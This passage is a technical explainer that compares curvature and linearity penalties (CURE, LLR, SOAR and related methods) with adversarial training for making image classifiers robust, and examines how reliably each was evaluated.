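3. Compute the input gradient again at the new point.
4. Square the length of the difference between the two gradients, multiply by $\gamma$, and add the result to the loss on the original image.
5. Update the weights to lower the total.

In the thread *Recreating CURE curvature regularizer* on a PyTorch forum, a user quotes the line of a public implementation that does the subtraction. The line subtracts the two losses and then differentiates the difference. The reply explains that this gives the same answer as subtracting the gradients, because differentiation is linear. The line also makes PyTorch keep a record of the calculation, since step 5 has to differentiate the penalty a second time, with respect to the weights.

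Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack. They also needed only 20 epochs of fine-tuning, whereas adversarial training usually starts from scratch. But the number of passes understates the computation, because the second differentiation makes the weight update slower. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, added a very similar penalty to one-step adversarial training. They counted 3 passes for their method and 20 for twenty-step PGD, a reduction of 85%, but training ResNet-18 for 50 epochs took about half as long, at 106 minutes instead of 214.

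For CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a normally trained ResNet-18 with $\gamma = 4$ and a normally trained WideResNet-28x10, a much larger network, with $\gamma = 8$. They raised $h$ steadily from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then held it there. Because the penalty no longer divides by $h^2$, the effective weight on squared curvature is $\gamma h^2$. Raising $h$ therefore also phases the penalty in. At $h = 0.3$, for example, the weight is 4% of its final value. For SVHN, they fixed $h$ at 1.25 and raised $\gamma$ from 4 to 8 and then to 12.

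### How much robustness the penalty produced

The CIFAR-10 test used twenty-step PGD at radius 8/255, and the SVHN test used ten-step PGD at radius 12/255. The last column below uses the formula for the share of robustness recovered.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% | 83% |
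| WideResNet-28x10, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% | 90% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.9% | 28.4% | 33% | 86% |

CURE also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images, much as adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2% with CURE and to 79.4% with adversarial training. The WideResNet's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.1% with CURE and to 87.3% with adversarial training.

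Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the figures in the adversarial-training column from other papers and did not train those networks themselves. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Mądry and colleagues, and better training recipes have since achieved higher accuracy under attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 against ten-step PGD and got 50.0% when they tested it with 50 steps and ten restarts, a harder test than the one behind CURE's 36.3%. CURE recovered at most 73% of that baseline's accuracy under attack, which is still a large share.

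Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried other attacks on the WideResNet to check whether the penalty had only hidden the gradients from PGD. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 or 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also tried SPSA, which estimates the slope from the loss at randomly shifted images instead of computing a gradient. Accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%, so it was a weaker attack than PGD. Athalye and colleagues list the opposite result, a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one, as a warning sign. On 1,000 test images, the two attacks also pushed the scores of the correct and incorrect classes about equally far, except on a few images where SPSA did better.

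These checks make complete masking very unlikely. The measured robustness could still be a few points too high, because AutoAttack did not yet exist and both extra PGD runs were longer versions of the same attack.

### Does this make low curvature the cause?

The CURE penalty lowered the curvature. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the largest eigenvalues, averaged over images, reached about 4. After CURE, the whole curvature profile lay roughly between −0.04 and 0.06 and looked very similar to the profile after adversarial fine-tuning.

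The penalty uses only one direction, but total curvature fell along with the curvature in that direction, while robust accuracy rose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the total during fine-tuning from 100 random directions at each of 1,000 images. With CURE, successfully attacked SVHN images also came to resemble digits of the class that the network mistook them for, as researchers had already noticed with adversarially trained networks.

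Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred from these results that the fall in curvature is what makes adversarially trained networks robust. But if CURE makes the loss about as flat as adversarial training does, a difference in flatness at the image can't explain why CURE is less robust. The comparison is loose, because the curvature profile that CURE matches comes from a network fine-tuned adversarially with DeepFool for 20 epochs, while the robustness baselines come from networks trained by Mądry and colleagues. Still, it suggests that adversarial training also improves robustness by some means other than flattening the loss at the image.

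Higher-order effects could be part of the explanation, because gradients that agree at two points can still differ between them or further out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested both these effects and a poor choice of $\gamma$ and $h$ as possible causes.

There is a simpler candidate. CURE lowers the loss only on unperturbed images, so nothing in its objective directly requires the network to be right about attacked ones. Two later experiments added that requirement while keeping the curvature penalty:

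- Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images with CURE's penalty added. It scored 47.3% at 8/255. FGSM training without the penalty collapsed to 0.02%.
- Huang and colleagues got 45.8% from the same kind of combination, against 9.1% for FGSM training alone and 44.4% for training with PGD.

Both combinations beat CURE's original 36.3% by about ten points. Huang and colleagues also found less curvature in their network than in the one trained with PGD, and suggest that this may be why theirs did better. But their PGD baseline scored almost six points below Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, and their combination scored nearly three points below that stronger baseline. It is safer to conclude that the curvature penalty keeps the one-step attack accurate, while the loss on attacked images trains the network to classify them correctly.

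Andriushchenko and Flammarion report a negative result that is harder to reconcile with the idea that flatness is enough for robustness. They had designed a penalty, GradAlign, to stabilise one-step adversarial training. It penalises any difference in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. When they used GradAlign without any attacked images, robustness did not significantly improve.

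GradAlign differs from CURE in two ways that might account for this. It uses random directions, which mostly miss the strongly curved ones. It also doesn't depend on the gradient's length, whereas CURE's penalty falls if the whole loss surface is scaled down, so part of CURE's success may come from a smaller slope.

### How different is CURE from adversarial training?

The answer depends partly on how far away CURE's second gradient lies, and here the published settings are ambiguous. The direction $z$ has length 1 and 3,072 entries of equal size. A step of $h = 1.5$ therefore changes each pixel value by

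$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.027 .$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of 0.027 is a tiny fraction of the smallest change an image file can record. If the code first divides pixel values by 255, as image-classification code commonly does, the step is 6.9/255, close to the attack radius of 8/255.

Their curvature measurements favour the second reading. For an eigenvalue of 4, a step along its direction with the Euclidean length of a full 4/255 attack would raise the loss through the curvature term by about 1.5 if pixels are on a 0 to 1 scale, which is believable, but by about 98,000 on a 0 to 255 scale. So the network probably received pixel values on a scale close to 0 to 1. In that case, the second gradient comes from an FGSM adversarial example at nearly the full test radius. On SVHN the same conversion gives 5.8/255,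 a little under half the test radius.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe CURE this way, and write its penalty with the FGSM perturbation in place of $hz$. At every training step, CURE computes a new adversarial example for the current network and adjusts the weights using the gradient at that example. Adversarial training also starts by finding a new adversarial example, so one could object that the robustness comes from using these examples and that the flatness is incidental.

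Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues anticipated some of this. They argued that CURE makes the gradient regular and does not minimise the loss on perturbed images. Earlier work had found FGSM training useless against stronger attacks, so they concluded that CURE's success using the same directions must come from the regularity.

Later evidence undermines the second part of the reply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images with a step of 7/255, almost exactly CURE's distance on the 0 to 1 scale, and stopped before robustness could collapse. The network's accuracy was 45.4% under 50-step PGD at 8/255. Training on FGSM examples at that distance can evidently make a network robust without a curvature penalty.

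The first part holds up better. Write $\delta$ for the FGSM step and split the loss at the attacked image into three pieces:

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x) + \text{(the error of the linear prediction)}.$$

CURE and FGSM training use the same adversarial example but minimise different quantities. FGSM training lowers the whole sum. CURE lowers the first piece and, by keeping the gradient steady, usually makes the third piece small, but it does not directly penalise the middle piece, the slope multiplied by the step. A network with a steep, straight loss can therefore have no CURE penalty and still fail on FGSM images. The opposite failure ruins FGSM training. The loss bends so sharply that the gradient at the image no longer leads to a harmful change, so the network does well on FGSM images despite having a large CURE penalty.

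A cleaner experiment would penalise curvature along directions unrelated to an attack, as the random-direction formula from which CURE began would do. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that CURE, used alone, works better with the FGSM point, which agrees with the original paper. This result fits both accounts. The FGSM direction may help because curvature is high along it, so that one backward pass removes more curvature, or because it is the direction of the attack.

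Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, came closer to separating the two. They searched for the most curved direction by starting from a random vector $v$ of length 1 and taking ten small steps that increased $\|Hv\|$, rescaling $v$ after each one. They then penalised the final value of $\|Hv\|$. They applied this penalty to the differences between the predicted class's score and each of the others, not to the loss, and also penalised the gradients of those differences. With ten classes, the search takes about 90 Hessian-vector products per image, so it needs much more computation than CURE, which uses a single direction.

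On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the penalty that included curvature performed about as well as a penalty on the gradients alone up to a perturbation size of 4.0, and better beyond it. It also did better on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs. Mustafa and colleagues tested each network with two versions of PGD, using 50 steps and ten restarts, and kept the worse score. Penalising curvature therefore seems to add some robustness even when the direction doesn't come from an attack. But both datasets consist of small greyscale images and are much easier than CIFAR-10, and on Fashion-MNIST adversarial training did better than the curvature penalty up to a perturbation size of 4.0.

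## What happens when departures from linearity are penalised?

CURE compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at only one other point, so the loss can still curve elsewhere in the allowed region. In 2019 Qin and colleagues proposed the local linearity regulariser (LLR), a penalty that searches the whole region for the change to the image at which a linear prediction of the loss is least accurate. Networks trained with LLR withstood strong attacks about as well as adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, and sometimes better. Most of that robustness remained when Qin and colleagues removed the part of the penalty that acts directly on the gradient.

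### How linearity limits an attack

For a change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the linear prediction of the new loss is $\ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)$. Its error is

$$g(\delta) = \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x) \right| .$$

The linearity error $\gamma(\epsilon, x)$, which Qin and colleagues had tracked during adversarial training, is the largest value of $g(\delta)$ within the radius.

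To see how $\gamma$ limits an attack, add and subtract the linear prediction:

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\big].$$

The size of the bracket is $g(\delta)$, which cannot exceed $\gamma$, so for every allowed change

$$\left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)\right| \le \left|\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\right| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

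A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, called this result trivial. It is easy to prove but holds for any differentiable loss, whereas the curvature bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumes a quadratic loss.

The earlier linear classifier, with weights of ±0.05 and a score of 4.6, shows how the bound works. The table compares it with a classifier that gives the same score with weights a tenth of the size. In both cases, each pixel value can change by up to 8/255.

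| | Weights of ±0.05 | Weights of ±0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the image | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Largest rise that the gradient predicts | 0.048 | 0.0048 |
| Linearity error γ | 0.751 | 0.0013 |
| Highest loss that the bound allows | 0.81 | 0.016 |

The bound proves that no allowed change can fool the second classifier, because the loss stays below log 2 (about 0.69). It gives no such guarantee for the first classifier, which the FGSM change fools. In this example the bound is exact, because the FGSM change produces both the largest predicted rise and the largest error.

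Both classifiers have linear scores, but $\gamma$ is more than 500 times larger for the first, because the cross-entropy loss is curved and a steeper score covers more of the curve. A small $\gamma$ can therefore result from a shallow slope in the scores as well as from their linearity. Qin and colleagues prove, under an approximation, that a small $\gamma$ also limits the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

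### The penalty and its search

Qin and colleagues train the network to minimise

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\, \gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu \left|\delta_{\text{LLR}}^\top \nabla \ell(x)\right| ,$$

where $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the change at which the linear prediction fails worst. The weight $\lambda$ controls the penalty on departures from linearity, and $\mu$ controls a separate penalty on the slope towards $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$. One training step works as follows:

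1. Compute the loss and the input gradient at each image.
2. Pick a random change $\delta$ within the radius.
3. Move $\delta$ in the direction that increases $g(\delta)$, and bring it back inside the radius if it has left.
4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Add both penalties, evaluated at the final $\delta$, to the loss on the original image, and update the weights to lower the total.

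Qin and colleagues used 10 or 15 search steps for CIFAR-10, depending on the network. For ImageNet, they used 2 steps at radius 4/255 and 10 at radius 16/255. They raised the radius gradually from zero during training.

The search is closely related to CURE. Apart from its sign, the derivative of $g$ with respect to $\delta$ is

$$\nabla \ell(x+\delta) - \nabla \ell(x),$$

the same difference between gradients that CURE penalises. LLR uses this difference to decide where to look next, and then penalises the error in the loss at the point it reaches. The random start is necessary because the difference is zero at the image itself, so a search from there would not know which way to go.

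Adversarial training searches for the change to the image that raises the loss most. LLR runs a similar search, but for the change that makes the linear prediction of the loss most wrong, whether the true loss is higher or lower than predicted. The network may still classify the image correctly after that change. If the loss is steep but perfectly linear, PGD quickly finds a harmful change, while LLR's search finds no error because the linear prediction is exact everywhere.

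A network can evade a one- or two-step training attack by making its loss jagged, which masks its gradients. Under LLR, however, this jaggedness increases the penalty, provided that the search finds some of it. Qin and colleagues designed LLR to prevent this evasion, so that a short search would be enough.

This also answers another NeurIPS reviewer, who asked why minimising an upper bound should work better than minimising the rise in loss directly, as PGD training does. PGD training minimises the loss only at the point its attack reaches, where the loss can be far below the true maximum.

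A third reviewer questioned the slope term. The bound requires the linear prediction to be small for every allowed change, so the natural choice is to penalise the size of the whole gradient. LLR penalises the slope in only one direction, so the gradient could still be large in others.

### Results with the full penalty

The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a WideResNet-40-8 at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Qin and colleagues trained every network in the table themselves. They replaced ReLU with its smooth version, softplus, because LLR's theory requires a smooth loss. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unperturbed images against stable predictions on perturbed ones.

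| Training method | Unperturbed images | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |

The untargeted attack pushes the input towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and the multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class separately. Both use 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

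Adversarial training was slightly more accurate than LLR under the untargeted attack but three points less accurate under the multi-targeted one. Its accuracy fell by 5.5 points between the two attacks, while LLR's fell by 2.1. Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have masked the gradients to some extent. LLR's figure is the only one of the 49 that Croce and Hein did not lower, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%.

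The lead over TRADES is less certain. One reviewer pointed out that well-trained TRADES networks usually score about 84% to 85% on unperturbed images, and suspected that Qin and colleagues had not tuned theirs for robustness. When they attacked the published TRADES network, which has a slightly different architecture, it scored 52.58%, almost the same as LLR.

These were leading results in 2019. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a much larger network, a WideResNet-94-16, as the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

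LLR's advantage was larger on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 at radius 4/255 and tested it on the first 1,000 test images. Under the untargeted attack, LLR scored 47.0% and adversarial training 39.7%. LLR was also more accurate on unperturbed images, at 72.7% against 69.2%. LLR took 7 hours to train on 128 of Google's TPU v3 cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training, mainly because its search took 2 steps and the training attack took 30. LLR has no such speed advantage when its search takes 10 or 15 steps, as on CIFAR-10, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe the computation it requires as comparable to that of PGD training.

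At radius 16/255, LLR was no more robust than a published adversarially trained network and was less accurate on unperturbed images. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for the adversarially trained network, and its accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 51.2%, compared with 64.1%.

The training settings may be partly to blame, because they raise the radius from 0 to 16/255 over 90 epochs but stop training after 55. If both numbers are right and the radius rose steadily, the network never trained at a radius above about 10/255.

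Qin and colleagues offer a different explanation, that an attack radius of 16/255 is too large for a fair test. In their example, the attack removed the curb beside a bobsled and imprinted faint objects on the white background. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) disagreed after looking at ImageNet images attacked at the same radius. They could see the changes, but did not think any of them clearly altered what a person would recognise.

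### Results without the slope term

Qin and colleagues also set $\mu$ to zero, leaving only the ordinary loss and $\gamma$, and trained a WideResNet-28-8 on CIFAR-10 with one or two search steps. They compared this with adversarial training that used the same number of attack steps. The last column gives accuracy under the multi-targeted attack at 8/255.

| Training method | Steps | Unperturbed images | Robust accuracy |
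|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0.0% |
| LLR without the slope term | 1 | 93.03% | 1.6% |
| LLR without the slope term | 2 | 90.46% | 44.5% |

With two steps, LLR produced a robust network, while adversarial training produced one with no robustness. To check that the penalty had reduced departures from linearity, Qin and colleagues measured $\gamma$ on test images with a separate 50-step search. The values for the two-step LLR network closely matched those for a network adversarially trained with 20 steps, while the values for the network adversarially trained with two steps were much higher. That network's adversarial perturbations also looked like random noise, which is often a sign of masked gradients.

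The 0% exaggerates the contrast, because two-step adversarial training does not always collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 48.4% from it with a smaller network, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. They think the difference probably came from their learning-rate schedule and their use of plain sign steps instead of the Adam optimiser. The test is good evidence that penalising $\gamma$ can prevent a collapse and make a network robust, but weak evidence that LLR beats well-tuned adversarial training at the same number of steps.

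A separate ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method, shows how much the slope term contributes under the full training recipe. Robust accuracy is measured under the multi-targeted attack at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the untargeted attack at 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | γ only | γ and slope term | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-8 | 49.38% | 51.13% | 48.79% |
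| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 41.3% | 47.0% | 39.7% |

On CIFAR-10, removing the slope term lowered accuracy by less than two points, and the network was still as robust as the adversarially trained network. Qin and colleagues report that ordinary training leaves accuracy at zero under attack, so penalising $\gamma$ alone recovered about 100% of the robustness gained by adversarial training. The two-step version recovered 91%.

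On ImageNet, removing the slope term lowered LLR's score by 5.7 points, which cut its lead over adversarial training from 7.3 points to 1.6, or 16 images out of 1,000. Penalising departures from linearity alone was enough to match adversarial training, but most of LLR's lead depended on penalising the slope as well.

### What this adds to the case for flatness

LLR is a better test of the causal claim than CURE for two reasons. Its robustness baselines come from the same researchers and use the same architecture, activation function and attack, so differences between training recipes affect the comparison less. The recovery is also nearly complete, even without an explicit penalty on slope, which would be hard to explain if flatness were only a by-product of training on attacked images.

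LLR is less separate from adversarial training than it first appears, however. Suppose that the true loss at $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is above the linear prediction. This always happens when the logits are linear, because the cross-entropy loss then curves only upwards. In that case

$$\gamma = \ell(x+\delta_{\text{LLR}}) - \ell(x) - \delta_{\text{LLR}}^\top \nabla \ell(x),$$

and one way to make $\gamma$ smaller is to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Adversarial training does exactly that, at a point chosen in a different way. CURE's objective contains no loss on a perturbed image, so this is a new complication.

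The slope term makes the overlap much greater. For ImageNet at 4/255, Qin and colleagues gave the ordinary loss a weight of 3, $\gamma$ a weight of 3 and the slope term a weight of 6. Write $s$ for $\delta_{\text{LLR}}^\top \nabla \ell(x)$, the rise that the gradient predicts, and suppose that it is positive. The objective is then

$$3\,\ell(x) + 3\big[\ell(x+\delta_{\text{LLR}}) - \ell(x) - s\big] + 6s = 3\,\ell(x+\delta_{\text{LLR}}) + 3s .$$

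The loss on the original image cancels out, leaving the loss on a perturbed image plus a penalty on the slope. In this case, the 47.0% result comes from a form of adversarial training combined with a slope penalty, so it provides little evidence about the effect of flatness alone.

With the slope term switched off, the cancellation leaves $-\lambda s$ in the objective, which rewards the network for being steeper towards the perturbed point. Ordinary adversarial training has no such reward, so using $\gamma$ alone is a more independent test. It is still not fully independent, because $\gamma$ contains the perturbed loss and a small $\gamma$ also limits the gradient.

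Penalising slope can also reduce departures from linearity. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with a gradient-norm penalty, which contains no linearity term. Its average linearity error, measured between random points, was about 190 times smaller than that of the normally trained network.

Where linearity is tested also matters. Rocamora and colleagues devised that random-point measure and turned it into a penalty called ELLE. They normally add it to FGSM training, but they also tried it on SVHN with no attacked images. At radius 12/255, the network was 5.07% accurate under twenty-step PGD, compared with 32.17% when training included FGSM images. Each figure comes from a single run.

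Rocamora and colleagues conclude that enforcing linearity uniformly is not enough, and that training needs information about the direction of attack. This could mean that flatness does not protect networks trained without attacked images, or that the random points missed the most curved directions, as they may have with GradAlign.

When Qin and colleagues trained a network using LLR with one search step, its loss was smooth in a plot around one test image, but its robust accuracy was only 1.6%. The plot covers only two directions, so it may miss the worst departure from linearity. A low $\gamma$ across many images would make this network a counterexample to the claim that flatness is enough for robustness.

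### Related penalties

The simplest alternative, a gradient-norm penalty, limits the slope of the loss at an image but not across the rest of the allowed region. ELLE limits departures from linearity on average, and takes little compute because it needs only three extra loss evaluations and no second differentiation. GAT, which Rocamora and colleagues also describe, penalises differences between the logits at an image and at a random corner of the allowed region. It therefore pushes the network towards being locally constant, a stricter condition than being locally linear.

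In *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed penalising the steepest slope anywhere in the region:

$$G(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|\nabla \ell(x+\delta)\right\|_1 ,$$

where the subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. By "flatness" they mean a shallow slope, not low curvature. Following the loss along a straight line from the image to the changed image gives the bound $\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \epsilon G$, because the slope never exceeds $G$ on the way. At radius zero, the penalty becomes an ordinary gradient-norm penalty.

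Limiting $G$ also limits the linearity error. The true and predicted changes in loss are each at most $\epsilon G$ in size, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed $2\epsilon G$. Limiting $\gamma$ does not limit $G$, since a steep linear loss has a large $G$ and a $\gamma$ of zero. The bound on the loss from $G$ can also be much looser than the one from $\gamma$. For the linear classifier with weights of ±0.05, the bound from $G$ is 2.68, while the bound from $\gamma$ is 0.81, which is the true maximum.

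Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Under 40-step PGD, their network reached 96.82% accuracy, compared with 95.63% for LLR and 95.37% for adversarial training. They took LLR's regularisation weights from Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, which may not suit MNIST.

They also plotted the loss around two images, found it "flat rather than linear", and concluded that robustness depends on flatness in their sense and not on linearity. The plots cannot support that conclusion because a constant loss is also linear, so a surface that looks level has both properties.

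## How close do the penalties come to adversarial training under stronger attacks?

In the original papers' CIFAR-10 results, CURE fell four to seven points short of adversarial training, while LLR came out three points ahead. These results are not comparable, because LLR was tested against a much stronger attack and only Qin and colleagues trained their own baselines. The gap between CURE's 41.4% and LLR's 52.8% reflects differences in architecture, activation function, training recipe and attack, as well as in the penalty.

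### Re-testing CURE with a stronger attack

Qin and colleagues attacked the published CURE network and a published adversarially trained one. They also trained their own version of each, using the same WideResNet-28-8 architecture with softplus activations. All the attacks use radius 8/255.

| Network | Unperturbed images | Weak 20-step attack | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
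| CURE, published | 80.76% | 39.76% | 38.87% | 37.57% |
| Adversarial training, published | 87.25% | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% |
| CURE, softplus | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training, softplus | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |

Under the strongest attack, CURE was 7.0 points behind adversarial training in the published pair and 3.4 points behind in the matched pair, which is the better comparison. If an ordinary network scores zero, CURE recovered 84% of adversarial training's robustness in the published pair and 93% in the matched pair.

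Retraining raised CURE's score by 7.9 points and adversarial training's by 4.3. Qin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to their learning-rate schedule. Changing the activation function from ReLU to softplus in a larger network, WideResNet-40-8, also raised adversarial training's score from 46.89% to 49.79%, but made almost no difference to TRADES. Choices unrelated to the penalty can evidently change a score by about as much as the gap between CURE and adversarial training.

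The gap also narrowed as the attacks got stronger. In the softplus pair, it fell from 8.2 points under the weak attack to 6.7 and then 3.4. Adversarial training lost 8.0 points between the weakest attack and the strongest, while CURE lost 3.1. If CURE had mainly made adversarial examples harder for weak attacks to find, the gap should have widened.

### AutoAttack on the released networks

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the networks released with the CURE and LLR papers. The table also includes two adversarially trained networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one from Rice and colleagues (2020). The middle columns show results for three of AutoAttack's four components.

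| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, scale-free loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.65% | 33.70% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.72% | 38.50% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| LLR | 55.70% | 52.85% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, Rice | 57.00% | 53.43% | 61.37% | 53.42% |

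AutoAttack lowered the two published CURE figures by 2.6 and 2.9 points and those for the two adversarially trained networks by 3.0 and 4.6 points, so CURE's original evaluation was no more optimistic than theirs. Some other defences in the AutoAttack evaluation lost more than 30 points. Square Attack was weaker than both gradient attacks on every network in the table, as is normal when gradients are usable.

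CURE and LLR are real defences, but their relative strength depends on which adversarially trained network they are compared with. The larger CURE network has 87% of the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' network, and LLR has 120%. Compared with Rice and colleagues' network, they have 72% and 99%. The architectures differ, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. Still, LLR's lead over adversarial training in 2019 was small enough that a better adversarially trained network erased it within a year.

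### A second-order penalty that did not hold up

The second-order adversarial regulariser (SOAR) looked much better than adversarial training until its developers tested it with AutoAttack. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) started from the same quadratic approximation of the loss that motivates CURE, but they bounded the combined effect of slope and curvature instead of penalising only the curvature term.

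To do this, Ma and colleagues combine the Hessian $H$ and the gradient $g$ at the image in one larger matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} H & g \\ g^\top & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For an image with $d$ pixel values and a per-pixel limit of $\epsilon$, they show that the quadratic approximation of the loss cannot exceed

$$\ell(x) + \frac{d\epsilon^2+1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Mz\| - \frac12 ,$$

where $z$ is a random vector with standard normal entries. Training penalises the middle term, estimated from one random vector per image. The bound is loose, because it replaces the per-pixel limit with a much larger Euclidean ball that contains every allowed change.

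Early versions computed the penalty at the original image, and the networks lowered it by becoming almost 100% confident. For example, doubling the weights of the linear classifier from earlier sections, from ±0.05 to ±0.1, doubles its score from 4.6 to 9.2 but leaves every decision and every adversarial example unchanged. At the image, the gradient of the loss becomes 49 times smaller and the curvature 24 times smaller, so a penalty on those two quantities falls even though the classifier is no more robust.

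LLR's penalty does not reward the same change. Doubling the weights raises the largest linearity error within 8/255 from 0.75 to 0.93, because LLR searches the whole allowed region for errors and the loss is still high on the far side of the boundary. This may partly explain why LLR held up under AutoAttack.

Ma and colleagues deal with the problem by moving away from the image before applying the penalty. They pick a random point within half the radius, take one gradient-sign step, and compute both the loss and the penalty at the resulting point. SOAR therefore trains on attacked images, so even a good result would not have isolated the effect of smoothness.

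They trained a ResNet-10, a small network, on CIFAR-10 and compared it with ten-step adversarial training at radius 8/255.

| Attack | Adversarial training | SOAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.64% | 87.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 42.86% | 56.06% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 42.17% | 54.69% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy | 41.57% | 53.40% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, scale-free loss | 38.99% | 18.25% |
| Square Attack | 47.84% | 35.94% |

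SOAR's accuracy was 13 points higher than adversarial training's under twenty-step PGD but almost 21 points lower under the scale-free attack. Running PGD for fifty times as many steps had lowered SOAR's accuracy by less than two points. Fifty random restarts had also failed to reveal the weakness, as had attacks transferred from other networks and SimBA, an attack that uses only the network's output scores.

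The two decisive changes were a loss that ignores the scale of the logits and a separate attack on each wrong class. Croce and Hein define the untargeted form of that loss as

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 4 and 2. The scale-free loss is −0.75, and stays at −0.75 if every logit becomes 100 times larger. The cross-entropy loss falls from about 0.003 to practically zero.

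Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, may partly mask gradients, or may rest on an approximation that is too inaccurate at this radius. Masking seems to be at least part of the explanation, because Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients, did far more damage than cross-entropy PGD. The network still kept some robustness. At 4/255, it scored 52.64% under the scale-free attack, compared with 60.11% for adversarial training.

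A version of SOAR that penalised only the slope scored 24 points lower than SOAR under twenty-step PGD, but nine points higher under the scale-free attack. PGD, the weaker test, ranked the two penalties in the wrong order and made SOAR's second-order term look like a large improvement.

Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the CURE or LLR results, which suggests that these penalties are sensitive to training details. But Qin and colleagues retrained CURE successfully, and the AutoAttack results come from released networks.

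### The penalties in a common setup

Rocamora and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with each penalty and tested every network with AutoAttack. The table gives averages over repeated runs, with accuracy on unperturbed images in brackets.

| Training method | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR, random perturbations | 42.18% (75.02%) | 16.92% (42.81%) |
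| CURE | 43.60% (77.74%) | 18.25% (52.49%) |
| GradAlign | 44.66% (80.50%) | 17.46% (44.35%) |
| ELLE | 42.78% (80.13%) | 18.28% (59.73%) |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 46.95% (79.11%) | 24.77% (59.64%) |

At 8/255, the penalties came within five percentage points of adversarial training. At 16/255, they were between 6.5 and 7.9 points behind. This second gap is larger than it sounds, because a network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores 10% under any attack, and CURE's margin above that 10% was only 56% of adversarial training's.

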